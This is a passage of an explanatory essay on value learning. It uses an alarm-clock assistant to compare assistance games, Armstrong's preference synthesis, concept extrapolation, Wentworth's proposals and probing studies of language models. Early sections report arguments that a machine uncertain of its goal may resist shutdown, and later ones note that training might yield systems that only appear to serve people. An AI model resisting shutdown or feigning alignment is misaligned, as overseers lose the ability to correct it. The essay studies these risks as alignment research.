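| A large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does a working robot | No |
| Compensation for shutting down, when avoiding the switch costs a little | Shuts down | Yes |
| The same compensation, when avoiding the switch gains a little | Avoids it | No |

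Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should be a small module that engineers can verify separately, and that it should work even if the rest of the program is badly wrong. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi similarly gives the machine a separate utility function for deference that ranks above its task reward. The machine then no longer has to be uncertain about its goal to accept being switched off.

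A machine whose deference depends on uncertainty about its goal can also stop deferring without any programming error. Suppose it considers three goals equally likely and would achieve 1 by pursuing the right one and 0 otherwise. Guessing would achieve 1/3 on average. If people know the goal and could achieve 0.6 without the machine, letting them switch it off is better than guessing, but staying on and watching them until it knows the goal is better still, because it could then achieve nearly 1. If it expects to learn this way, it has a reason to resist being switched off even before it has learned the goal. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes this as an objection from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute to the work of Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. The name *fully updated deference* refers to a machine that has already learned all it can.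 Making the goal impossible to learn from people does not help, because the machine would then have no reason to think that people know better.

Defenders of assistance games answer that if the machine has learned the right goal, people lose little when it stops deferring. That is fair, but whether it learns the right goal depends on its human model and its list of possible goals. If Ana's answers are right 70 per cent of the time, asking her is worthwhile only while the assistant's probability that she wants to run is between 0.3 and 0.7. After the sixty mornings in the table, that probability is about 1 in 26,000. If each protest counts as much as one answer, she would have to protest twelve times to bring the odds back to even. If the assistant models people as claiming to like running because it sounds good, no number of protests would be enough.

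*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* shows that machines can also end up resisting correction after small changes to any of three other assumptions: that the game has only one round, that the human is rational, and that asking the human carries no penalty. The essay also suggests that behaviour short of full corrigibility (full acceptance of correction) might still protect people from the worst outcomes.

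### When the model describes something other than Ana

An assistance game assumes that an agent produces the behaviour the machine learns from. Steiner objects that the real source of the machine's inputs is the whole universe. Whether the phone registers a snooze depends on Ana, the touch screen, the dark winter morning and her partner's arm. A machine that can't model everything will model some part of this, and nothing in the game guarantees that the part will correspond to a human being. The assistant will infer a blend of two people's wishes if the part includes Ana's partner, or a wish for silence if it includes only the reflex that moves her thumb. An accurate account of human biases would not help, because the assistant would apply it to the wrong thing.

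Steiner's informal objection applies to a machine that has to find people in raw sensory data. In systems such as AssistanceZero, programmers label which moves are the human's, so the objection does not apply.

Such a machine may also have a world model that predicts Ana better than its human model does. Suppose the human model expects her to say yes to "Shall I wake you for a run?" 70 per cent of the time if she wants to run and 30 per cent if she doesn't. With even odds on her goal, it expects a yes half the time. The world model has noticed that she says yes 95 per cent of the time at ten in the evening and 5 per cent of the time at six in the morning. If the machine predicts her answers with the world model but interprets them with the human model, then before it asks in the evening it can expect its belief that she wants to run to rise to

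0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.68

If the machine asks in the morning, it can expect its belief that Ana wants to run to fall to 0.32, so it can choose what it will learn about her by choosing when to ask. If it got more reward for believing that she wants to run, it would have a reason to ask in the evening. Using the world model for both purposes would remove this inconsistency, but it might also remove the variable for what Ana wants.

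There is some reason to keep the two models separate. Milli and Dragan prove that a human model that predicts behaviour better can be worse at inferring goals. Their example, adapted to Ana, covers nine mornings on which someone knows her goal. She wants to sleep on three of them, and she snoozes on two and lies awake on one. She wants to run on the other six, and she lies awake on two and gets up on four.

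| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Wants to sleep: snoozes / lies awake | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| Wants to run: lies awake / gets up | 1/3, 2/3 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| Probability of the behaviour, given the goals | 0.0033 | 0.0008 |
| Probability of the goals, given the behaviour | 0.125 | 0.148 |

Model A predicts Ana's behaviour four times better than Model B, but Model B is better at inferring her goals when she lies awake, because its error happens to correct for a wrong starting assumption. Both models start with even odds that she wants to run, but she wants to on two mornings out of three.

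Complete separation is impossible because the machine has to use its conclusions about Ana when it plans, and its human model relies on its world model to identify what she did. Carey gives the example of a person who always chooses a good action over a bad one, but the machine's world model treats the two as the same action. The machine predicts that action perfectly, then carries out the bad version itself.

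### Limiting the damage

A designer could give the assistant several human models at once, and it would then take longer to become certain that Ana prefers sleep. But it still couldn't use her record to distinguish between models that fit it equally well, and if every model on the list is wrong, more data will again favour the least bad one. Milli and Dragan tried a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models, which predicted the teachers much better than either model alone but didn't help the pedagogic robot infer the reward function any better.

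The machine can also check how well its model fits and become cautious if it fits poorly. In one test by Milli and colleagues, the robot obeyed the first ten orders and worked out how many of them it would have followed if each had been the first it received. If it would have followed too few, it went on obeying. In simulations, this helped robots that were unaware of some things people cared about, and the other robots did no worse after the trial period. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac likewise expect a robot that sees very improbable actions to lose confidence and do nothing. But the robot in Carey's example of the two confused actions would pass this kind of test, because its predictions are perfect. An assistant that wrongly believes Ana prefers sleep would also pass, since she snoozes as expected. Even an assistant that noticed a poor fit would still have to decide whether to follow Ana's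 choice when she sets the alarm or her choice when she presses snooze.

A machine is more likely to accept correction if it allows for more possible goals. Milli and colleagues found that robots which considered irrelevant features were more obedient than robots with the correct list, and eventually did just as well. Robots with features missing were less obedient than they should have been, and sometimes did worse than if they had obeyed. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that a system that modifies itself could create this problem by discarding concepts it doesn't need for its reward. If it can no longer represent consent, for example, it will treat corrections about consent as noise. The argument is theoretical, and the paper doesn't claim to have confirmed it in deployed systems. But wider goal spaces also leave room for the strange reward functions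 in Skalse and Abate's proofs, which a narrower space might exclude.

Designers can also learn the human model from data, and the Lunar Lander experiment suggests that this can improve inference. But in that experiment, as in AssistanceZero's Minecraft games, the researchers knew what people were trying to do. To learn how far Ana's snoozing departs from what she wants, the assistant would need data from some mornings when what she wanted was already known.

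## Can preferences be assembled from a person's own mental models?

Every evening, as Ana sets her alarm, she imagines a morning with a run and prefers it to one without, though no log records what she really wanted on any of her sixty mornings. In 2019 Armstrong published version 0.9 of a research agenda for building a person's whole utility function from comparisons like this. The function would score every possible history of the world, including the past, because people care about things like not speaking ill of the dead.

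In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong divides the work into finding the comparisons and combining them. He says most people argue with him about how to combine them, but he thinks finding them matters more because it determines what preferences are made of.

Armstrong also uses the finding to get around his and Mindermann's theorem about behaviour. The parts of a brain don't come with labels, so he supplies one by defining a preference as a comparison that a person makes within a mental model. He calls this definition a normative assumption. Under it, two people who behaved identically in every situation could still have different preferences.

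### From comparisons to a utility function

A partial preference compares two situations that differ in only one respect. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives examples such as "this painting is better than that one" and "I don't like getting punched". In the interview, Armstrong describes someone who would like to take a friend to the cinema. The person's mental model contains the film, the person and the friend, and the rest of the universe could be quite different without affecting the preference. Each preference also has a weight, which measures how strongly the person feels about it.

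People have few such comparisons in mind at any moment, so the machine has to ask, or work out what they would answer if asked. Armstrong restricts it to *one-step hypotheticals*, brief descriptions of an imagined situation, because a long description could give someone a preference they didn't already have. For Ana, one might be "You wake at six feeling rested. Would you rather run or stay in bed?" Some short questions still lead to a long chain of reasoning. In one of Armstrong's examples, ten firefighters could save a relic from the fire at Notre-Dame, with a 10 per cent chance that all of them die. A person's answer would combine several partial preferences, which the machine would have to separate.

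The machine then has to translate the terms of the mental model into its own world model. This is the *symbol grounding problem*, the question of what connects a symbol to the thing it stands for. Armstrong proposes to solve it by prediction. If a pattern of brain activity stands for rabbits, it should help predict that a rabbit is nearby or that the person is about to talk about rabbits. If a pattern that someone has labelled "hunger" occurs only during sex, the label is wrong.

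Ana's log would mislead a machine that relied on this test alone. The pattern in her brain that stands for a run has not preceded a run in sixty days, so it would look more like a symbol for setting alarms. The machine would need to hear her talk about running, or to have data from a time when she ran. Armstrong also uses the other concepts that normally go with a concept, which he calls its web of connotations. These can replace the concept where it stops making sense. For example, someone who prefers "natural" products usually assumes that they are healthy, traditional and non-polluting, and those ideas still make sense in situations where "natural" does not.

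Next, the machine groups similar preferences and extends each group to situations the person has never considered. A fear of being mugged in one alley might become a dislike of violence and theft anywhere. Suppose that Ana's answers fall into three groups, about rest, running and free evenings, and that each group scores three possible routines from 0 to 10. The groups need a common scale before the machine can add them up. In 2019 Armstrong was using a normalisation that gives the best outcome a 1 and the average outcome a 0:

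normalised score = (score − average score) / (best score − average score)

| Routine | Rest | Running | Free evenings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep until seven, no run | 10 → 1 | 0 → −1.5 | 10 → 1 |
| Run at six | 1 → −2 | 10 → 1 | 10 → 1 |
| Sleep until seven, run after work | 10 → 1 | 8 → 0.5 | 1 → −2 |

The machine multiplies each normalised score by its group's weight and adds the results. Armstrong expects this sum to produce compromises on its own, because people's preferences are rarely exact opposites.

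The next step uses Ana's wish to be a runner. Armstrong calls a preference about one's own preferences a *meta-preference*, and uses it to raise or lower the weights of those preferences. Suppose Ana's wish to be a runner doubles the weight of running, and another wish, not to give in to comfort, reduces the weight of rest by a third.

| Stage | Weights for rest, running, evenings | Sleep in | Run at six | Run after work |
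|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her preferences alone | 3, 2, 2 | **2** | −2 | 0 |
| With her wish to be a runner | 3, 4, 2 | −1 | 0 | **1** |
| With her wish not to give in to comfort | 2, 4, 2 | −2 | **2** | 0 |

The assistant would let Ana sleep, suggest running after work or wake her at six, depending on how much it lets her meta-preferences change the weights. Armstrong does not specify how much it should, saying only that a weak meta-preference need not overrule a strong ordinary one, and that a wish to be thin does not automatically outweigh the desire for a slice of cake on the table. He expects most people's meta-preferences to favour their long-term wishes, as Ana's do here.

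The time of day matters too, because Armstrong's function describes a person at one moment or over a short period. At ten in the evening, Ana might give rest so little weight that the first row would already look like the last. Averaging over a longer period would reduce the influence of passing urges, but Armstrong warns that it would also leave more room for her preferences to drift or for someone to manipulate them.

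"I want to be a runner" could also count as an *identity preference*, a preference about what kind of person to be. Armstrong thinks identity preferences are more fragile than preferences about the world. He suggests combining them with a smooth minimum, which stays close to the lowest score. Suppose one routine scores 1 for being a runner and −0.5 for being a good friend, while another scores 0.2 for both. The first has the higher sum, 0.5 against 0.4, but the second has the higher minimum. A designer who treated Ana's wish as both an identity preference and a meta-preference would count it twice.

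Even the normalisation can decide the outcome. A fourth routine, in which Ana gets up at six and sits in the kitchen, might score 1 for rest, 0 for running and 10 for free evenings. It is no better than running at six in any respect, and nobody would choose it, but including it changes the averages. With weights of 3, 4 and 2, running at six now scores 3.0 and running after work −0.5, so the assistant would wake her at six instead of suggesting an evening run. Armstrong says he has not found a normalisation with all the formal properties one would want, though several seem acceptable to him.

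He expects choices like these to change the outcome without making it much worse. His example is a person split evenly between two theories of how to value populations, one based on total happiness and the other on average happiness. A powerful machine working from a 45–55 split would create a very different future from one working from an even split, but someone who is roughly undecided should find either about as good. His expectation is plausible for Ana, who could live with any of the three routines, but it is harder to be sure of when some possible outcomes are much worse than others.

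### Why Armstrong speaks of synthesis

Armstrong describes human preferences as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and he does not think Ana has a true utility function for a machine to find. The machine can deal with contradictions by weighing preferences against each other, and with change by looking at a short period. It needs safeguards against influencing the answers. But no procedure can look up a preference that a person doesn't have. If a pill could give Ana a runner's fitness while she slept, her present preferences might not settle whether she would want it. The answer would depend on how the machine extended what she thinks about running.

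Armstrong is also wary of idealising people until all their preferences and meta-preferences agree, which philosophers call *reflective equilibrium*. Someone with very simple preferences, or none, gets there easily, so pushing for agreement could discard most of what a person values. Armstrong imagines a man who wants to be more compassionate and repeatedly changes himself into the person he currently admires. He comes to value insects as much as people, then rocks as much as people, and finally removes the people because they damage mountains. Armstrong would rather have a messy result that stays close to the person's original preferences.

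He still wants the result to be a utility function, because he thinks other kinds of preference tend to drift. Someone who would swap chocolate mousse for cherry pie, cherry pie for maple pie, and maple pie for the mousse could keep swapping in a circle, and which dessert they end up with depends on the order of the offers.

One commenter on the agenda further concluded that, because the utility function belongs to the machine's model of the person, no "actual preferences" remain for the machine to check its answer against once designers have chosen the model and the procedure. Armstrong replied that this was partly why he spoke of synthesis instead of learning.

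### Objections to the procedure

Steiner liked the agenda better than most proposals, but he compared it to early image recognition, where researchers designed visual features by hand for years until much larger networks that found their own features did better. He suspected that a big enough model might work out the steps of Armstrong's procedure, or better ones, without anyone specifying them. Another critic pointed out that people recognise cats without being able to explain how, yet programs built just for cats tend to do worse than general methods.

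Armstrong answered in the interview that image classifiers can be scored, so researchers can remove a hand-made rule that lowers the score. Nobody can score a synthesis of Ana's preferences in the same way, because anyone who knew the right answer would not need the synthesis. Rules such as "don't simplify too much" are meant to prevent disasters that more data would not prevent. This is a good defence of hand-made rules for combining preferences, but a weaker one for finding them. Whether a pattern in Ana's brain stands for running is a question of fact, and we might answer it better with a large model than with a hand-designed test. Armstrong told the critic who had brought up cats that general methods might well learn how people understand each other, given the right data, but that this would not settle the underdefined cases.

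Steiner's objection to the translation step is more serious. To translate "run" out of Ana's mental model, a machine must already know that she has a mental model, what it is about and which alternatives she is comparing. This knowledge requires the artificial intentional stance, which the procedure was supposed to help provide. Armstrong does not dispute this. In a short summary of the agenda, he starts from the premise that a machine can't infer what people want without a human *theory of mind*, the ability to understand what others think and want, and says that designers will have to build one in deliberately. His prediction tests could show that a translation is bad, but they don't show where to look for a good one.

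The translation step has to handle other difficulties too. One commenter values positive conscious experiences and asked how machine learning could extend that preference to every physical system when nobody knows how to tell which systems are conscious. Armstrong agreed that standard methods couldn't yet do this and said it was a symbol grounding problem.

Steiner also distrusts the use of meta-preferences, because people often make claims about how they should reason that would be disastrous if a machine acted on them. He thinks the procedure relies so heavily on meta-preferences because it gathers many separate answers without an explicit model of the person to keep them consistent.

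The same commenter asked how anyone could be confident that the procedure, even if a machine carried it out perfectly, would capture what people care about. Armstrong had argued that a rough version would be enough to avoid obvious disasters. His example was a machine that considers ending all human contact because contact is sometimes painful. People can see that this conflicts with almost everyone's preferences, so he argued that a very intelligent machine could see it too. The commenter objected that a machine's intelligence is no evidence that a procedure people wrote separately is correct. This leaves a conditional argument that if the procedure is a good definition of human preferences, an intelligent machine should be able to approximate it without making mistakes that people would recognise.

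As evidence that the definition is good, Armstrong pointed to the agenda's safeguards and said that more research was needed. The procedure includes all of a person's preferences, so a strong wish that nobody should kill everyone counts against any result that implies killing everyone. It also gives less weight to preferences about extreme situations, and designers can test it in simple environments before relying on it. Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* applies the procedure to a robot with contradictory and underdefined preferences about sorting two kinds of object. Working through the example suggested to him that there might be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences than the agenda's. He put the chance of reaching safe AI by this route at 10 per cent or a little more, and the chance that some of the ideas would help other methods at 95 per cent. People might not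 accept even a good synthesis from a machine.

### When the machine's concepts change

Re-describing people as mechanisms threatens this design less than it threatens a predictor that has to discover their goals unaided, because Armstrong puts the agent-level description into the definition of the target. Ana's utility function is whatever the procedure produces from her mental models, and a machine that learned to predict her neuron by neuron would have no reason to change that definition. It might even apply the definition better, because it could work out how she would answer questions nobody had asked her.

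The translation step can fail, though, if the machine's world model changes. The procedure refers to Ana, to what she imagines and to running, and the machine has to identify all of these in its model. If that model comes to contain only molecules, the old translations no longer refer to anything, as with the strawberry in Steiner's example.

Armstrong calls this kind of breakdown *model splintering*. It happens when the features that someone used to define a goal no longer fit the world, or stop occurring together. *Concept extrapolation* is the task of extending the goal to the new features. In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he gives the example of temperature. The everyday idea splits into at least two concepts, a quantity in physics that relates energy to entropy and the feeling of being hot or cold. Someone who wants a warm house probably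 cares about the feeling.

He also outlines a way to compare an old model with a new one. Each model consists of features and a probability distribution over their values, and a translation connects the two sets of features. For example, the ideal gas law relates pressure, volume and temperature. If a gas contains one type of atom, a model of bouncing atoms gives the same probabilities when translated into those terms, so the new model only adds detail. If the gas contains several types, the probabilities may differ, so the old model was partly wrong. A machine could make the same comparison between its molecular model of Ana and its older model of her as someone who runs or sleeps. But a translation that preserves the old predictions may still not preserve what she cared about, and the test doesn't check for this. Armstrong was unsure whether the formalism would be useful for more than organising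 his thoughts.

His company, Aligned AI, began with images. In one dataset, every smiling face has the word "happy" on it and every other face has "sad". A program rewarded for the "happy" pictures can't determine whether the face or the word matters. When it is later shown smiling faces marked "sad", it is supposed to detect the mismatch and propose both the face and the word as possible goals. Even simple images contain many features that could vary independently. If a picture shows one zero above another, people see two digits, but any curve of either digit would be enough to identify the picture as a zero. Unlabelled pictures of a zero above a one give the program evidence that the upper and lower digits can differ.

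For Ana, a run has always been both exercise and time outdoors, and a treadmill would separate the two. The assistant could keep both readings of her preference and look for a plan that does reasonably well on each, which Armstrong suggests as a cautious default. This works only if the readings do not conflict completely. If one reading is that she wants to run and the other is that she never wants to run, no plan could satisfy both.

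Armstrong says no theory shows that concept extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail. He believes, but has not proved, that it could solve part of the symbol grounding problem. If a machine were rewarded for videos of happy people, the best-fitting explanation would be that its designers wanted such videos. But he thinks that if the machine had a good model of the world, the next simplest explanation would be that they wanted real people to be happy. A machine that had stopped representing people could not use that explanation.

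By 2026 he had made this problem the centre of his approach to alignment, under the name *value generalisation*. In *Value generalisation theory of change* (2026), he wants a machine to be able to prevent human suffering even if it sees the world as quantum fields instead of agents. *Value generalisation 2* (2026) explains why improving a predictor would not achieve this. A predictor can test its concepts against the world and drop those it doesn't need, so it might discard "humans" and "money" and model atoms directly. A value system has to keep something in the role of "human", even if the concept helps little with prediction, and it has no observations to test its choice against.

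This agrees with Steiner's argument about prediction but puts the remedy in the machine's goals. Armstrong proposes tying each moral concept to an empirical one. If the empirical concept of a human splits into new concepts as the machine learns, the machine looks for the combination of them that best continues the moral concept. Someone still has to define the best continuation, so designers need normative assumptions about how to extend preferences as well as where to find them.

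Armstrong thinks that today's language models can't generalise in this way as humans do, but his illustration is weak evidence. He told Claude 5 Fable about a man who grabs a small, pale and rather stupid "fellow" by the neck and denies that he is human. The model recognised the story of Diogenes, who held up a plucked chicken to mock Plato's definition of a human as a featherless biped. But it didn't consider that the fellow might be a chicken. Armstrong concedes that the prompt was misleading, and a commenter pointed out that Diogenes' audience could see the bird. Armstrong's plan doesn't depend on the claim. If AI systems are learning to generalise like people, he considers it more urgent to build the ability into their goals.

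The work was still at the planning stage in August 2026. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, a follow-up on putting the theory into practice, Armstrong (2026) says he needs investment or grants and a small research team. The team would develop methods for noticing when a situation has changed in a way that matters to people's values, choosing the right concepts for the new situation, and reaching a decision. He hopes the results will include demonstrations on toy problems. He also expects the research to make AI systems more capable, because methods for extending values would help them extend other concepts too.

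### Starting from the physics

June Ku's MetaEthical.AI starts with a mechanistic description of a brain and defines which beliefs and desires the brain has. It combines Dennett's intentional stance with the philosopher David Chalmers's account of when a physical system carries out a computation. Roughly, a person has the beliefs and desires that best explain how their brain works and what they do. A desire can be about the outside world, not just the person's own sensations, if that explains the brain better. One commenter on the proposal asked for whom the explanation would be better. A being like Dennett's Martians would have no use for it, and the commenter would want to tell such a being to model people by people's own standards. In reply to an earlier form of this worry, Ku said that physical states count as beliefs or desires when they play the right role. If the proposal fixes that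 role in advance, people still have desires even if a better predictor has no use for the concept, but the choice of role is then a normative assumption.

In Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, later renamed physicalist superimitation, a machine forms hypotheses about which computations the physical world is running. It looks for agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently, identifies its user among them and infers what the user wants. Each possible utility function U receives a weight proportional to 2^(−K(U)) / P, where K(U) is its complexity and P is the probability that a random policy would serve U at least as well as the user does. If only one random policy in 1,024 would do as well, U gains as much weight as it would from being ten bits simpler. The definition of an agent is part of the mathematics, so a more detailed physical model does not remove it. But the formula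 favours goals that the user is good at achieving, and Ana has been much better at sleeping in than at running. Her mornings would be evidence that she wants to sleep, and evidence that she wants to run would have to come from the rest of her life.

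## Can the concept of a human agent be found inside a learned world model?

Armstrong, Ku and Kosoy each write a definition of preferences or agents into a machine's goal. A designer could instead train a system to predict the world, look inside it for a concept of what people want, and make that concept the goal. *Alignment By Default* (Wentworth, 2020) argues that such a concept might be there, and explains why even a perfect predictor could lack it in a usable form.

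Wentworth imagines a model that simulates every molecule of a group of people. The model contains their values just as their bodies do, so it predicts everything those values lead them to do. But a designer who wants to use the values as a goal still has to specify which patterns among the molecules are the values. Wentworth calls this specification the *embedding* of the values in the model. He concludes that predictive power alone does not define human values, much as Dennett's Martians could predict the stockbroker without knowing what he wanted.

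The same goes for trees, since a molecular simulation of a forest has no variable for "tree". Yet neural networks of many designs do have one, which may be a single neuron or a direction in the space of the network's *activations* (the numbers it computes as it processes an input). Wentworth argues that this is because "tree" is a natural abstraction. The pattern of a tree's bark affects the air next to it, but noise wipes out that effect long before it reaches anything far away. Only a little information about the tree matters at a distance, and the concept summarises it. Unlike a simulation with unlimited memory, a real system can't keep every detail, so it has to rely on such summaries.

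Wentworth thinks that "human" is a natural abstraction in the same way. Values are a property of humans, as a branching pattern is a property of a tree, and he expects them to be a distinct part of the concept of a human. He gave about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained for prediction would end up with a simple embedding of human values. Much of his doubt was about how properties such as values fit into the theory.

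Ana's example shows why that doubt is reasonable. A friend across town who wants to predict whether she will enter a race next spring needs to know that she would like to run. Her employer only needs to predict when she will get to work, and knowing that she always snoozes is more useful for that than knowing she would like to run. On Wentworth's definition, a natural abstraction should not depend much on which distant events one is predicting. Ana's wish to run would therefore qualify only if it helped to predict many different things about her life.

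### How many examples would it take?

If the concept is already in the world model, a few examples might be enough to pick it out. One commenter on the essay compares this to a stranger who doesn't speak your language and points to two power sockets in turn. You assume the stranger means sockets, not places to avoid touching with a screwdriver. Another commenter uses learning theory to explain why so few examples might be enough. The number of examples a learner needs grows with the length of the description it is looking for, and a concept that takes millions of bits to describe in terms of raw data may take only a few in terms of concepts the learner already has. Choosing among 1,000 equally likely concepts takes about ten yes-or-no examples (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10), if each is correct and rules out half of the remaining concepts.

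Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, found some support for this. They gave each simulated learner a fixed table, derived from a language model or from people, of how similar 50 described actions were to one another. In each of 1,000 rounds, the learner chose one of ten actions and received a noisy score based on people's judgements of how moral it was. Learners whose tables were closer to people's learned the scores faster, chose fewer actions that people thought wrong, and did better on actions they had not seen. The same pattern held for ten aspects of value, including honesty and fairness. The result shows that human-like concepts help a machine learn people's judgements, but the experiment treated those judgements as the right answers, so it does not show that they are what people want.

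In practice the examples come from some process, such as Ana answering questions, and the learner may pick out that process in place of her wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that her assistant has a concept of what she wants and 1,000 unrelated concepts that predict her answers no better than a coin. It also considers the concept "what Ana says she wants", which it starts by treating as 1,000 times less probable than "what Ana wants" because it is more complicated. Some of her answers are wrong in a predictable way, since she claims to want a run when she would rather sleep. If e is the share of wrong answers and

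H = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂ (1 − e)

then each answer favours "what Ana wants" over an unrelated concept by 1 − H bits on average, and favours "what Ana says she wants" over "what Ana wants" by H bits. Each bit doubles the odds.

| Wrong answers | Answers until "what Ana wants" is as probable as all the unrelated concepts together | Answers until "what Ana says she wants" overtakes it |
|---|---|---|
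| 5% | 14 | 35 |
| 10% | 19 | 21 |
| 20% | 36 | 14 |

With 10 per cent of the answers wrong, the designer would have to stop asking after about twenty answers. With 20 per cent wrong, there is no good time to stop. If her mistakes were random instead, no concept could predict them, so "what Ana says she wants" would have no advantage. Wentworth hopes for data of this kind, good enough for the learner to use its concept of human values but too noisy for it to work out how people collected the data. He concedes that such data may not exist.

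If a simple embedding existed, he put the chance that training would find it at 10 to 20 per cent. Multiplying that by 70 per cent gives 7 to 14 per cent. He put the whole path's chance of success at about 10 per cent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He most expected it to fail by producing a system that had learned to look as though it was doing what people wanted.

### Redirecting the search

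A designer who could read a network's concepts would not have to rely on luck. In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, Wentworth proposes to set the goal by hand, a strategy he calls "Just Retarget the Search". A *search*, here, is a process that looks for plans that score well on some goal. The strategy has three steps:

1. Find the system's internal concept for whatever its designers want it to aim at, such as what the user intends.
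2. Find the internal search process.
3. Rewire the search so that it looks for plans that score well on that concept.

If Ana's assistant had learned to plan for as many taps on its screen as possible, an engineer would replace "taps" with "what Ana wants" as the goal of its planning. The assistant would keep its knowledge of alarms, doorbells and Ana. For Wentworth, the main attraction is that nobody would need to hope that training had given the assistant the right goal.

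The strategy assumes that capable systems contain a general search that can take a new goal. One critic in the discussion thinks they probably won't, because a system that can perform 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans. Training would instead favour rules of thumb that suggest a few good plans at once, and these would be specific to the old goal. Another commenter gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, whose table of solved endgames would be useless if its goal became to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game.

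Wentworth answers that a system can also generate rules of thumb for new goals. In a maze, for instance, the straight-line distance to the exit, ignoring walls, is a useful guide wherever the exit is. He adds that people redirect their own planning all the time. For example, a colleague of his had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, and to ship books abroad by Christmas. The critic came to accept that a system might contain a planning routine that it calls repeatedly for smaller problems, and that engineers might redirect the outermost call. But he still expected most of the skill to lie in specialised habits.

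Neither side in this exchange has evidence from a real system. The objection seems to be more a reason to expect a redirected system to work less well than a reason to think redirection is impossible. Ana's assistant, with habits suited to collecting taps, would still have to learn which kind of help makes her better off over a year. One participant accepts this loss, arguing that an inefficient system with the right goal may still be good enough if people can redirect all the systems that matter. Another points out that engineers who could detect a wrong goal but not change it could restart training and try again.

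### Which concept is the right one?

In the first step, somebody has to decide which internal concept counts as what Ana wants. A good world model might contain separate concepts for what she says she wants, what she usually does, what she would endorse after a week of thought, and what people her age tend to want. Each might be compact and easy to find, but that gives the engineer no reason to prefer one over another, so the choice is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann described. The engineer makes it by labeling part of a network, whereas the designer of an assistance game makes it by writing down a human model.

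One commenter on *Alignment By Default* splits "human values" into two concepts. The first is what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection, which the commenter might not recognise even after seeing ten examples. The second is what people refer to when they use the phrase. A system that reads human language will certainly have this second concept, and engineers could look for it by typing the words and seeing which neurons respond. But the commenter calls it a contradictory mess, and expects that a machine maximising "human values" as the average YouTube video uses the words would produce a lot of showy virtue and little good.

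In reply, Wentworth said he was fairly confident only that the *inputs* to human values are natural abstractions. People care about things like trees, cars and other people, not quantum fields. He was much less confident about the values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the concept of a tree does. He later wrote that almost everyone he had talked to about the essay had missed this distinction. A world model that has "Ana", "run" and "bed" as compact concepts would solve much of Armstrong's translation problem, because a machine could tell what Ana's preferences are about. The machine would still need another way to learn how she ranks running against sleep. Wentworth also guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express in a system's internal concepts than "human values".

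The engineer also doesn't know what form the concept takes, a problem Wentworth considers unsolved. Anyone can test a supposed tree neuron by showing the network pictures of trees. But Ana's wants might be a number for each outcome, a set of comparisons, or something that changes between ten in the evening and six in the morning, and an engineer who expected the wrong form could overlook them. A reviewer of the essay argued that this approach, like inverse reinforcement learning, has to identify the right form. Wentworth replied that he need not assume people have a utility function, only that whatever they do have is simple to express in the learner's concepts. That answers the objection for a learner that finds the concept through training, but an engineer would still have to recognise it.

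Two studies from September 2026 show that a neat structure in a model's representations can simply reflect wording. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examined how a language model represents written profiles of people's tastes. Editing a profile moved its representation smoothly, and the profiles formed well-separated groups. The researchers then labelled 1,500 users by the genre, such as romance or crime, that dominated their actual reviews. Agreement between these labels and the groups was 0.0008, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The groups reflected how the profiles were worded, not what the users liked to read or watch.

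*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) found a direction for "user" in the middle layers of a language model. Pushing activations along it made the model write more like a user, raising the average score for user-likeness from 1.51 to 3.76 at one layer, while pushing towards "assistant" lowered it to 1.05. The model uses this direction, but the scores measured qualities such as brevity and pacing, so the direction may represent a writing style. An engineer looking for "the user" could therefore find this direction and connect value learning to something that has no wants.

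### What researchers have found in language models

Researchers usually look for a concept with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and check whether the output changes as expected. Even then, the result may hold only for the kind of text they tested.

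In a talk, Viegas (2024) described probes that she, Yida Chen and colleagues had trained to read a chat model's representation of its user, including gender, age, education and socioeconomic status. The socioeconomic probe was 97 per cent accurate. It predicts that a user who types "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" is wealthy, but Viegas cautioned that it might be detecting merely words associated with wealth rather than a wealthy person.

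Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for representations of belief using stories where such wordplay is less help. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a co-worker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version, but in the other she misses it and falsely believes the pitcher still holds oat milk. Probes on many of Mistral-7B's *attention heads*, the components that move information between words, could identify what was really in the pitcher. Probes for Noor's belief did no better than chance on most heads, but they were more than 80 per cent accurate on a group of heads in the middle layers.

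The researchers then shifted those heads' activations in the direction that represented "believed by the character but false" and asked the models what the character believed.

| Model | Right when the character sees the change | Right when the character misses it | Right in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B, steered | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 73% | 47% | 37% |
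| DeepSeek-7B, steered | 63% | 74% | 38% |

Steering in random directions had almost no effect. For Mistral, the last column nearly doubles, so steering made it better at telling the two versions apart. The column hardly changes for DeepSeek, whose gain on false beliefs came with a loss on true ones, as one would expect if steering had mainly made it more likely to answer that characters are mistaken. The same direction also helped Mistral predict a character's next action, though by less. When the character had missed the change, its accuracy rose from 30 to 40 per cent.

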